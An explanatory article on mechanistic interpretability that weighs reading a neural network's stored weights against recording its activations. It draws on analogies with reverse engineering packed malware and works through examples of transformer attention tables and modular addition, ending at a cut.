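# Recovering a neural network's computation: reading its stored weights or watching it run

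## Weights, activations and what running a network can add

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights or parameters. Training changes the weights step by step until the function does something useful, such as predicting the next word of a text. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the developer stores them in a file. To use the network, a computer loads the file and computes an output from an input. This computation is called a forward pass, and the intermediate numbers it produces are called activations. Activations vary with the input, while the weights stay the same.

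Nobody chooses the weights by hand, so a trained network comes without an explanation of how it works. Mechanistic interpretability tries to provide one. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* defines the field's work as reverse engineering the learned weights into algorithms that a person can follow, and compares it to turning a compiled program back into source code. Researchers can use static inspection, which examines only the stored weights, or runtime inspection, which involves running the network on inputs and recording or altering its activations. Most of the field's effort has gone into activations, which raises the question of what researchers can learn from running a network that they could not work out from its weights alone.

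### A network with two neurons

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two ReLU neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)  
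h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3)  
y = 2h₁ + h₂

The file for this network holds eight numbers: 1, −1 and 0 for the first neuron; 1, 1 and −3 for the second; and 2 and 1 for the output. Here are four runs.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Sums before ReLU | Activations (h₁, h₂) | Active neurons | Output y | Formula in force around this input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | both | 5 | 3x₁ − x₂ − 3 |
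| (2, 0) | 2, −1 | 2, 0 | first | 4 | 2x₁ − 2x₂ |
| (1, 3) | −2, 1 | 0, 1 | second | 1 | x₁ + x₂ − 3 |
| (0, 1) | −1, −2 | 0, 0 | neither | 0 | 0 |

The network is equivalent to four linear formulas with a rule for choosing among them. The eight weights determine all four formulas and the borders between them, the lines x₁ = x₂ and x₁ + x₂ = 3. The input only selects a formula, according to which side of each line it is on. A person could work out the last column by algebra without running the network.

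Each neuron is either on or off, so n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, but some of these may be impossible. If the second neuron were ReLU(x₂ − x₁), its sum would be the negative of the first neuron's, so the two could never be active together. Reading the weights is enough to prove this, whereas a million runs without a counterexample would only make it likely. Whatever their weights, three neurons with two inputs can show at most seven of the eight patterns, because three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions.

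The maximum number of activation patterns still rises quickly with the number of neurons. Ten neurons allow up to 1,024 patterns. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a model that is very small by current standards, with one layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons. That many neurons could allow up to 2^1,024 patterns, a number with 309 digits. The layer's input has only 256 dimensions, which lowers the maximum, but there are still too many patterns to list one by one.

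### Attention, the residual stream and features

Modern language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and use an embedding matrix to turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector starts a running total for the token's position in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the total into logits, one score for each possible next token.

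Two kinds of layer contribute. The MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) consist of neurons like those above, applied at each position separately. The attention layers carry information between positions. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and the output of one head at position i is

output at i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_O W_V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j. The matrices W_V and W_O are weights, and their product settles what the head copies from one place to another. The numbers Aᵢⱼ settle how much position i takes from position j. They are activations: the head calculates them afresh for each text, with the help of two further weight matrices. Attention therefore resembles the on/off patterns of the small network. All the possible connections are in the file, and the input decides which of them carry anything.

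Because the residual stream is a plain sum, a researcher can multiply the output matrix of one layer by the input matrix of a later one to find how strongly the first feeds into the second. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. They also point out that rotating the whole stream and adjusting every matrix to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A single coordinate of the stream therefore has no meaning of its own, so researchers need some other unit to interpret.

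The usual candidate for the unit of analysis is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) work from the hypothesis that features correspond to directions in activation space, though they offer three possible definitions of "feature" and don't firmly commit to any of them. A single neuron often doesn't correspond to a single feature, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

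Superposition is the leading explanation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a toy network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature has the value 1, a reading along its neighbour gives about 0.31 even though the neighbour is absent. A ReLU with a small negative bias can remove an error of that size, and the errors seldom add up because rare features seldom occur together.

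Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a stricter definition of superposition, which requires that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder of a stated type recovers each feature to a stated accuracy. They warn that polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, because perpendicular feature directions at an angle to the neurons also produce them. Researchers don't start with a list of a real network's features, so they have to estimate it from activations or weights.

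### The argument from determinism

A forward pass is a function, a = F(w, x, r), where w is the weights, x is the input, r is any random draws and a is all the activations. Someone who has w, x and r can work out a by hand with enough time, so in principle recording a run adds no information beyond what w, x and r already determine.

The random draws are included because language models usually sample each next token, and that token becomes part of the input for the next step. The argument holds once the draws are recorded. On real chips, rounding can make the last digits of a result depend on the order of the additions, but fixing that order removes the variation.

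The weights determine a network's activations on every input, but activations recorded on only some inputs do not determine the weights. Suppose an observer sees the example network run only on (2, 0) and (0, 1). The second neuron is inactive in both runs, so the recordings would be identical whether its bias was −3 or −30, although the two networks would behave differently on an input such as (1, 3).

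Running a network adds a choice of input, x. The file of weights doesn't list the questions people will ask the model or contain a copy of the text it learned from. Recordings made on real inputs carry information about those inputs, and so about the world in which the model operates. A run also saves calculation, because it computes only the line of the table that applies to the given input. The saving is small with two neurons and enormous with a thousand.

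*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes how researchers know every weight, can compute the output for any input and can repeat every experiment exactly, yet do not understand the system. In most sciences, researchers look for mathematics to fit what they observe, whereas here they have the complete mathematics from the start and run experiments to understand it.

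### Three senses of "reveal"

Whether weights "reveal" what a network does depends on which of three things "reveal" means, and people often switch between these meanings when they argue about it.

A fact about a network is *determined in principle* if the weights allow only one possibility for it. The weights determine the network's output on any given input, but not how often that input will turn up in use.

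Some facts about a network are *practical to compute*, but others take too much compute even in a small model. Turner, Wu and Batson rewrote their 2.9-million-parameter model as about 331 million virtual weights and wanted to know whether each one made the model's predictions better or worse. Calculating this for many of the weights would have taken too much compute, so they sampled 1,111 and measured the effect of each over a billion tokens. Large models require far more computation. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) mentions replacement networks with tens of millions of features. The number of possible connections grows as the square of the number of features, so these networks have at least a hundred trillion.

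Finally, a fact may be *understandable to a person*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file is a shorter description than the original but usually no easier to understand. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) propose a practical test: a person understands a network's decision-making when knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach another practical goal such as controlling it. A complete printout of activations does poorly on this test because, although it is exact and easy to produce, it doesn't help anyone predict the next run.

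### What each method needs

The table sorts the main interpretability methods by how much contact they need with a running network.

| What it needs | Method | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Virtual weights | The direct effect of one part of the network on another |
| Weights only | Singular value decomposition of an attention head | The directions along which the head copies most strongly |
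| Weights only | Formal proof | A guaranteed limit on behaviour over a whole class of inputs |
| Weights only | Weights given as text to a language model | An attempt to say what the network does without running it |
| Weights plus activation statistics | Coactivation weighting | A ranking of virtual weights that discounts links between features seldom active together |
| Weights plus activation statistics | Effectiveness scoring | A ranking of virtual weights by their estimated effect on the output over a body of text |
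| Activations from given inputs | Probe | A test of whether a simple classifier can find a named property in the activations |
| Activations from given inputs | Sparse autoencoder | A dictionary of candidate features |
| Activations from given inputs | Transcoder | A sparse substitute for one layer |
| Activations from given inputs | Logit lens | The next-token scores that an intermediate result would give by itself |
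| Activations from given inputs | Feature visualisation | An artificial image that strongly excites a chosen neuron |
| Activations from given inputs | Attribution graph | A diagram of which features influenced which on one prompt |
| Altered runs | Ablation | The change in output after the removal of a part |
| Altered runs | Activation patching | The change in output when activations from another run take the place of the original ones |
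| Altered runs | Steering | The change in output after the addition of a feature's direction |
| Altered runs | Parameter decomposition | A division of the weights into pieces, judged by what happens without them |

Fewer methods rely on weights alone than it seems. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) presents about as strict a case as possible, in which a language model receives another network's weights as text and cannot run it. The paper compares the task to reading a program. Few other methods avoid activations so completely. For example, computing virtual weights between features requires a list of features, which commonly comes from a transcoder or sparse autoencoder trained on activations.

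In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) come close to the strict standard with a method for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They object that activation-based explanations inherit the biases of the dataset the researcher used. Their method instead uses no images. It splits the matrix W_O W_V of each attention head into pairs of directions, one that the head takes in and one that it puts out, ordered by strength. To name the directions, however, they compare them with words and phrases passed through CLIP's text encoder, so the text half of the model does run. They also say in a footnote that a direction's actual contribution depends on the input and the attention scores. The method therefore lists what a head can write without measuring how often it does so.

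### Weights as a compiled program

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, has given the best-known argument for putting weights first. His *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) compares a network's parameters to a program's binary file, its architecture to the processor that runs the program, its activations to the contents of memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021), which Olah co-wrote, likewise treats weights as compiled instructions and calls them "the fundamental thing you want to understand".

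The argument behind the analogy is that the space of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so nobody can understand a large network by going through its inputs. Ordinary software also has too many possible inputs to go through, but programmers can understand it because its code is a finite description of what it does on every input. A network's parameters are also a finite description of what it does. There may be hundreds of billions of them, but Olah points out that operating systems are also very large and that people often manage to reverse engineer such programs.

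Sharkey and colleagues object that sparse autoencoders identify directions among the activations, which only interact with a network's mechanisms. The mechanisms themselves are in the parameters and the nonlinearities. On the podcast AXRP (2025), Lee Sharkey said that parameter space is closer to the computations and activation space is closer to their results. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, argues that a method that looks only at activations may find regularities in the network's input data that the network doesn't use. The reply to a sceptical reader in the comments accepted that this argument is not conclusive. It does seem more of a warning than a refutation, since a researcher can check whether a supposed feature affects the output.

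The opposing view is that a description of weights means little without the data they act on, and Olah agrees with much of this. A line of code such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who does not know what x and y are, and a parameter likewise makes sense only to someone who understands the activations it connects. Voss and colleagues used feature visualisation to label the neurons at each end of a weight, but in one case they still got a misleading result from the weights. Certain neurons in an image classifier detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. When Voss and colleagues multiplied the weights through two layers, they found almost no connection between these neurons and the earlier ones that respond to fine texture. The influence was actually strong, but it was positive in some images and negative in others, and the two nearly cancelled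 when the product added them together. The error came from a shortcut, leaving out the nonlinearities, and the full set of weights still contained the right answer.

Turner, Wu and Batson describe a case that is harder to dismiss. Their model has to complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, and the correct continuation after the token "IN" is "E". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Such weights, which they call interference weights, are by-products of superposition. Many connections share a stream of 256 dimensions, so some large weights arise that serve no purpose. They can't be identified by size, because in a feature for Chinese text the largest weights were exactly the useful ones.

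Running the model on data helped to tell them apart. When the three researchers ranked the connections from "IN" by their effect on the model's output over about 537 million tokens, "utions" fell by a factor of about 1,000 relative to the top connection, and "E" rose to second place. They could also delete the least effective 70% of all virtual weights while raising prediction error by only 0.01 nats. The remaining weights were still not a readable program, because there were tens of millions of them for a model with a single layer.

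*Circuit Insights* (2025) reports a milder version of the same problem. In a larger model, the tokens with the strongest weight connections to one feature were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", but none of them activated it. Another feature did, and the weights clearly showed that connection too.

"utions" never follows "IN" in a collection of text that the file of weights does not contain, so here the data adds information, not just convenience. But the stray weight is still part of the network, and it may affect the output if someone feeds the model a strange enough input. Olah, Turner and Conerly mention the hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make a network go wrong. An explanation of how the model handles ordinary text can therefore leave these weights out, but an explanation of everything the model could be made to do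 has to include them. Olah, Turner and Conerly say that ignoring them even for safety work "warrants serious scrutiny".

Olah still aims to read the weights, but his practice has changed with the evidence. In the 2025 note, he and his co-authors suggest that interference weights may be the main obstacle to reading a model as a whole. They say that attribution graphs, which describe one prompt at a time, were largely a way to avoid these weights.

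Other researchers have changed the network instead of the method. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which the great majority of weights are zero. The neurons in the resulting circuits often matched simple concepts, such as how deeply a list is nested, and the connections between them often made sense. For a fixed total size, though, models with more zeros were less capable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) then examined tens of thousands of nonzero weights individually and found that a person could make sense of a substantial fraction. An explanation still had to account for the weight's effect on the model's predictions, which can only be measured by running the model on text.

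## Packed programs: where the idea of unpacking comes from

People who talk of "unpacking" a neural network are borrowing a term from software security. A compiled program is a file of machine instructions, which an analyst can usually turn into readable form with a disassembler. This doesn't work on a packed program, because the file contains the real instructions only in compressed or encrypted form. A small routine restores them in memory when the program starts. If trained networks worked the same way, watching them run would have a decisive advantage over reading their stored weights, because the readable version would exist only during a run.

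Developers first wrote packers to make program files smaller. *SoK* (Ugarte-Pedrero, Balzarotti and colleagues, 2015), a study of the packers found in malware, reports that the vast majority of malicious programs had come to rely on them. Packing makes malware harder to analyse. It also makes malware harder to recognise, because an antivirus scanner that searches files for known malicious code won't find that code once it has been scrambled.

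### Nine instructions that restore a worm

Debray and Patel's *Reverse Engineering Self-Modifying Code* goes through the unpacker of Hybris-C, an email worm. The unpacker has only nine instructions, which work as follows.

1. Three instructions set a counter to 5,418, an address to the start of the packed code, and a key to a fixed starting number.
2. The fourth subtracts the key from the four-byte number at that address. The result is a piece of the worm's real code, and it replaces the scrambled number in memory.
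3. Three more add a constant to the key, move the address on by four bytes and take one off the counter.
4. The eighth goes back to the subtraction unless the counter has reached zero.
5. The ninth jumps to the start of the restored code, and the worm itself begins to run.

Suppose the real code contains the number 12 three times in a row, and the key starts at 5 and grows by 3 each time. The file then contains 17, 20 and 23. Someone reading it sees neither a 12 nor any repetition, and a disassembler would translate the three numbers into the wrong instructions. The unpacker subtracts 5, 8 and 11, which gives 12 each time.

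A memory dump is a copy of a program's memory at one moment. A dump from before the loop contains only scrambled code, and one from halfway through contains a mixture. At the ninth instruction, all of the worm's code is in memory, and an analyst who makes a dump then can read it like any other program. The dump covers what the worm would do in every situation, including those that never arose during the run.

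The file contains the key and the unpacking instructions in plain form, so a person could in principle do the 5,418 subtractions on paper without running the worm. *Automatic Static Unpacking of Malware Binaries*, by Coogan, Debray and colleagues, describes a tool that automates this approach. It uses static analysis to find the unpacking routine, then runs that routine separately from the rest of the malware. This avoids running the whole program, which can interfere with monitoring. The program may also contain a "time bomb" or "logic bomb", which does nothing until a certain date arrives or a condition is met, so an analyst who runs it before then may see nothing unusual.

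Reading the unpacker can be slow, however. Debray and Patel mention a sample of Rustock.C, a program for sending spam, whose first unpacker has 395 instructions. Only 55 of them do any unpacking, and the others cancel each other out.

### Choosing the right moment

In 2006, Royal, Halpin and colleagues introduced *PolyUnpack*, a tool that extracts hidden code automatically. It builds a model of the code visible in the file, then runs the program and compares the code that executes with this model. Any code that executes but isn't in the model must have appeared during the run, so the tool extracts it. For software, this comparison precisely defines what can be learned from running a program but not from reading its file.

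Royal and colleagues also proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will unpack hidden code. Such a procedure could also determine whether any program ever stops, which is the halting problem and is unsolvable in general. The proof applies to a computer with unlimited memory, but it explains why practical tools rely on rules of thumb.

Many of these tools assume that the whole program is in memory at some moment and that the last code to appear is the original. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues tested how often such assumptions hold. They ranked packers in six types by how hard it is to recover the original code, and applied the ranking to two collections. One had 685 samples made with 389 off-the-shelf packers. The other had 7,729 malware samples from 2007 to 2014 that seemed to use custom packing, and 6,088 of these unpacked something during the test.

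| Type | How the packer restores the program | Off-the-shelf (685) | Custom (6,088) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One routine restores everything, then jumps to it | 25.3% | 7.3% |
| II | Several routines run in sequence, each restoring the next | 8.2% | 12.4% |
| III | Several routines jump back and forth before the original program starts | 51.4% | 65.6% |
| IV | Parts of the packer keep running alongside the original, which is complete in memory at some point | 12.6% | 13.8% |
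| V | The packer restores the original piece by piece, as the run needs it | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| VI | The packer restores each piece and scrambles it again after use | 1.8% | 0.2% |

The first four rows add up to about 97% of the off-the-shelf samples and 99% of the custom ones, and in all of these a single dump could capture the whole program. It is harder to find the right moment and the right part of memory to dump. In 14% of the custom samples, the original code was not in the last layer to appear. One sample, protected with a packer called ACProtect, had up to 216 layers of code with the original in the second, so a tool that waited for the last layer would have captured part of the packer.

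These shares are uncertain because the system used a rule of thumb to separate packer code from original code, and it assigned a sample to Type III when it couldn't tell them apart. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues checked the rule by hand on some examples but had no labelled collection to measure its accuracy against. Another 1,641 samples unpacked nothing while the system monitored them, perhaps because they had nothing to unpack or because they needed a trigger the test didn't supply.

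### Programs that never appear whole

Armadillo, a commercial protection tool, has a setting that produces Type VI programs. It runs the protected program in one process and a supervisor in another. When the program reaches a page of memory that is still locked, the processor raises an error. The supervisor catches it, writes the real code into that page and lets the program continue. Only one piece of the original is readable at a time, so an analyst has to make many dumps and join them.

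Even then, the result may have gaps, because the packer never restores the code for paths the program doesn't take during the run. The analyst needs inputs that lead the program down every path. A researcher who records a network's activations on a limited set of inputs has a similar problem.

Some protection tools never restore the original code. They translate it into a private instruction language and add an interpreter, a program that reads the private instructions and carries them out. If 7 means "add" in the private language, the interpreter reads a 7 and performs the addition with its own code, so the original "add" instruction never reappears. A memory dump yields the interpreter and a list of private instructions, both of which may already have been readable in the file. The analyst has to work out what each private instruction does and then write an equivalent program, which could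 be correct without matching the original line by line. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues left these tools out of their ranking and described them as a separate problem that was still unsolved.

### Must the code eventually be decrypted?

*Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda's notes from a call with Itay Yona, records Yona's advice on programs that are partly encrypted or full of distracting code. Yona, an expert in reverse engineering software and hardware, had no general recipe but was optimistic. He argued that a person should be able to understand the program because the computer can, and that the code "must eventually be decrypted". He recommended assuming that a shortcut exists and looking for it.

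This is good working advice because nearly all the packers in the table eventually decrypt the code, but it is too strong as a general claim. With fully homomorphic encryption, a method of computing on encrypted data, a computer can in principle run an encrypted program without ever holding that program in plain form. The private interpreters are a more practical exception, because the computer does everything the original program would have done without holding the original instructions.

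Analysts must also turn what a computer can execute into something a person can understand. This step is usually small for ordinary packed software, because the restored code is a normal program and analysts have long experience reading those. It is most of the problem for a neural network, because the weights are in plain form from the start.

### Two reasons to run a program

Reverse engineers also run programs that aren't packed. Yona's example is cracking Photoshop so that it no longer asks for a serial number. A wrong number produces a pop-up message, so the analyst sets a breakpoint, an instruction to pause, at each place where the program can produce a pop-up. The analyst then types in a wrong number and sees which breakpoint stops the program and which functions led there. All of this code was already in the file, but running the program shows which small part of a very large file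 matters. Nanda was surprised to learn that reverse engineers rarely try to recover a whole program, and he compared this with his own wish to find the parts of a network that matter for a particular task.

Yona describes running the code on many inputs as the main technique. *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2019) reports a somewhat different order of work, based on watching 16 reverse engineers demonstrate recent projects. The participants mostly read code without running it while they formed an overview and chose which parts to study, and later ran the program to test specific hypotheses. The study was too small to show which order is more common or works better, but in both accounts people combine reading code with running it.

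There are two different reasons to run a program. An analyst has to run a packed program, or imitate its unpacker, before there is any code to read. An unpacked program like Photoshop is readable from the start, but it is so large that running it saves the analyst a lot of searching. In this respect, networks are much more like Photoshop than like the packed Hybris-C.

Debray and Patel divide a run into phases, with a new phase beginning whenever a program is about to execute code that it has modified during the current phase. Hybris-C has two phases, one for unpacking and one for the worm. An ordinary program has only one phase because it never modifies its own code. An ordinary forward pass also has one phase, because it reads the weights without changing them. (Some models carry a state that acts like extra weights, which complicates this.) Dumping the weights in the middle of a run would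 reproduce what was in the file.

A forward pass produces new activations in memory, but these are data, not code. When the two-neuron network from the previous section runs on the input (3, 1), its activations are 2 and 1. Those numbers describe the network's response to one input, whereas the code that Hybris-C restores describes the worm's behaviour on every input. The closest parallel in a network is the pattern of active neurons, which determines the formula that applies around the current input, much as a Type V packer restores only the code that the run needs. But the packer's other code stays scrambled until it runs, while anyone with the weights file can work out the network's other formulas.

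A network in superposition is somewhat like a packed program, because it stores more features than it has neurons. Unlike a packed program, it has no routine that separates its contents before using them, and it computes directly with the overlapping feature directions. Researchers can list the features one by one with a sparse autoencoder, but the autoencoder is not part of the network, and a different one might produce a different list.

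Yona also recommends thinking about a program as its author would have. Votipka and colleagues note that reverse engineers usually have neither the source code nor access to the developers, but ordinary software once had both. A trained network has no such author and no original text to recover, because its weights came out of training. Whether it has one readable form or several remains an open question. Nanda adds that software usually represents its inputs in standard ways, such as an image with a height and a width, while working out how a network represents anything takes a lot of effort.

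### When a network does have an original

Reverse engineers do recover an original neural network in one situation, when it has been compiled into a program for a device's chip. Companies often compile networks this way to run them on small devices such as smart cameras. *NeuroScope* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes such a program and recovers the network's architecture (its operations, their settings and their order) but not its weights.

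The file is hard to read here for much the same reason as with a private interpreter. Many of these programs consist of general-purpose code that can run any network and a data file, in the manufacturer's own format, that describes the particular one. The general-purpose code doesn't reflect that network's structure, so Wu and colleagues instead observe each operation's inputs and outputs. This works because an operation does the same mathematics whichever company's software runs it. For example, they can recognize an operation that ends in a ReLU by the many zeros in its output.

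The tool works in four steps:

1. It searches the program for nested loops of the kind that such operations need, then runs the program to see which of these loops it uses.
2. It records the numbers that each operation reads and writes.
3. Small neural networks, trained on 1.2 million artificial examples covering 12 kinds of operation, identify the operation and its settings. The tool takes a majority vote over ten different inputs.
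4. It connects two operations when the output of one is the input of the other.

Wu and colleagues tested this on six combinations of network and device, with 100 recoveries for each. Between 92% and 100% of the recovered architectures were identical to the original, and every error came from confusing two similar operations, average pooling and max pooling. *NeuroDeX* (2025) addresses the same kind of problem by combining dynamic analysis with a language model that interprets the compiled code.

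Even a method that scored perfectly on this test would recover only a list of operations, such as "convolution, ReLU, pooling". An interpretability researcher studying a model in its usual form already has this list, and it doesn't show what the learned weights detect.

Wu and colleagues could calculate these percentages only because they had the original architectures to compare with. They also tried the tool on a proprietary image classifier that came with a commercial circuit board. It recovered 58 operations, arranged exactly as in a well-known design called MobileNet v2. They didn't have the manufacturer's original to confirm the match, so they tested whether the recovered architecture was useful for an attack. They adapted a standard MobileNet v2 to imitate the classifier, used it to make slightly altered images, and showed these to the real classifier. At a medium level of alteration,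 the classifier's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 37.6%, compared with 49.9% when the attack used a different architecture. This supports the recovered design but doesn't prove it, since a close variant of MobileNet v2 might have worked as well. A readable account of a trained network's weights also has to be tested by what it predicts or makes possible, because there is no original to compare it with.

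## Transformers read from their weights

A network's weights are not scrambled, so in some small transformers a person can get readable tables just by multiplying the stored matrices together. Researchers have since read parts of larger networks this way, but they nearly always also ran the network, either to decide where to look or to check their findings.

### Two tables for each attention head

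In 2021, Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with attention layers but no MLP layers. They also left out biases and layer normalisation (a rescaling step), which complicate the algebra.

The simplest model of this kind has no attention either, only an embedding matrix, W_E, and an unembedding matrix, W_U. Their product, W_U W_E, is a table with one score for each pair of current and next tokens. The model can't use tokens before the current one, so it can at best learn how often one token follows another, such as how often "Obama" follows "Barack".

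Now add one attention layer. Let tⱼ be a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks which token is at position j, so that the residual stream there starts as W_E tⱼ. Putting this into the formula for a head's output gives

logits at i = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σ(heads) Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · (W_U W_O W_V W_E) tⱼ

The first term is the table from the simpler model. The matrix in brackets is the head's *output-value table*, which lists how much attending to each token raises or lowers the score of every possible next token.

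The attention weights Aᵢⱼ come from two more matrices. W_Q turns the vector at the current position into a query, W_K turns the vector at each position up to that point into a key, and multiplying query and key gives a score:

score from i to j = tᵢᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E) tⱼ

This bracket is the *query-key table*. It holds a score for every pair of tokens, and a high score means the first token attends strongly to the second. A function called softmax then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

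### A worked example

Elhage and colleagues call patterns such as "keep … in mind" skip-trigrams: an earlier token ("keep") and the current one ("in") together make a third ("mind") more likely. A head that does this fits into a model with a vocabulary of three tokens and a residual stream of two dimensions. The embeddings are (1, 0) for "keep", (0, 1) for "in" and (−1, −1) for "mind". The head's other weights work as follows:

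- The query is twice the second coordinate.
- The key is the first coordinate.
- The value is also the first coordinate, and the head writes three times the value into the second coordinate.
- The unembedding scores "keep" by minus the first coordinate, "in" by the first coordinate and "mind" by the second.

The query for "in" is 2 and the key for "keep" is 1, so the score is 2 × 1 = 2. Doing this for every pair gives the query-key table.

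| Current token | Score for "keep" | Score for "in" | Score for "mind" |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| in | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| mind | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The value for "keep" is 1, so attending to it writes (0, 3) into the stream, which adds 3 to the score of "mind". The output-value table is:

| Attended token | Effect on "keep" | Effect on "in" | Effect on "mind" |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep | 0 | 0 | 3 |
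| in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| mind | 0 | 0 | −3 |

The tables show, before any run, that the head at "in" will attend to an earlier "keep" and raise the score of "mind". For the text "keep in", the two attention scores are 2 and 0, which softmax turns into shares of 0.88 and 0.12. The head therefore adds 0.88 × 3 = 2.64 to the score of "mind". The direct path from "in" adds another 1, for a total of 3.64, while the other two tokens stay at 0. The model gives "mind" a probability of 95%, compared with 58% without the head.

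The entries in the "mind" rows serve no purpose. Some unwanted entries are unavoidable when three tokens share two dimensions, just as interference weights are in a larger model.

### Tables with billions of entries

A realistic vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues searched for the largest entries and found that most heads used much of their capacity for copying, meaning that attending to a token raises that token's own score. Some heads handled words that are split into tokens inconsistently. For example, "Ralph" is a single token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" without one, so these heads attended from "R" to an earlier "Ralph" and predicted "alph". Other entries took some outside knowledge to understand. An earlier "Israel" raised the score of "nes" after "K", because Israel's parliament is the Knesset.

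The tables also explained some of the model's mistakes. One table links the earlier token to the current one and the other links the earlier token to the prediction, so a head can't make one particular combination of all three more likely without affecting others. If it makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must do the same for "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors, which would have been hard to explain from the model's outputs alone.

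"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" summarises a whole output-value table by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector here is a weighted group of tokens that the table turns into a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. Positive eigenvalues suggest copying, because the group raises its own scores. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were mostly copying. However, a table can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens lower their own score.

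Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding a large database. They knew what every entry meant and how the model used it, but no one could keep so many entries in mind. The tables fully satisfy the first two of the three senses of "reveal", but only partly satisfy the third.

### Why a second layer is harder

Each head in a second attention layer receives the token's embedding plus everything the first layer added. With 12 heads in the first layer, this sum has 13 parts. The query and the key each contain all 13, so the score between two positions expands into 13 × 13 = 169 terms. All but one of these include attention weights from the first layer, which depend on the text. A second-layer head's attention scores therefore depend on the surrounding text as well as the two tokens, so they can't be listed in a table of token pairs.

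Elhage and colleagues still worked out one important mechanism, the induction head, which continues a sequence that has appeared before. If a text contains "green lamp" and later reaches "green" again, the head predicts "lamp".

1. A first-layer head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "lamp" now carries a record that "green" came before.
2. At the second "green", a second-layer head searches for a position with this record and finds "lamp".
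3. Its output-value table copies the attended token, which raises the score of "lamp".

They found this by alternating between reading the weights and running the model. From the weights, they calculated how strongly each first-layer head feeds each second-layer head. They looked at where the heads attended in the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book, and tested their idea on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are no help. Then they confirmed from the weights that the relevant tables had the positive eigenvalues that matching and copying need. They also used ablations to check that they could ignore chains in which one head passes on what another has moved.

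Reading weights has its own sources of error. A software bug made one diagram show the wrong quantity. The corrected diagram showed more connections between heads, and showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

MLP layers are a bigger obstacle. Matrix multiplication can show how strongly each token excites a neuron in the first MLP layer, and how each neuron in the last affects the logits. But it can't relate a neuron's input to its output, because the effect of the nonlinear function between them depends on the input. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads exchange information with them, so Elhage and colleagues expected their method to explain less than a third of the parameters in an ordinary model.

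### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with an MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For example, 100 + 20 = 120, which leaves 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually learned to answer the rest almost perfectly.

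It does this by turning numbers into angles, like positions on a clock face with 113 hours. Here w is 2πk/113, where the whole number k sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle.

1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these waves to get the angle of the sum, using cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching rule for the sine.
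3. For each possible answer c, the output matrices compute cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
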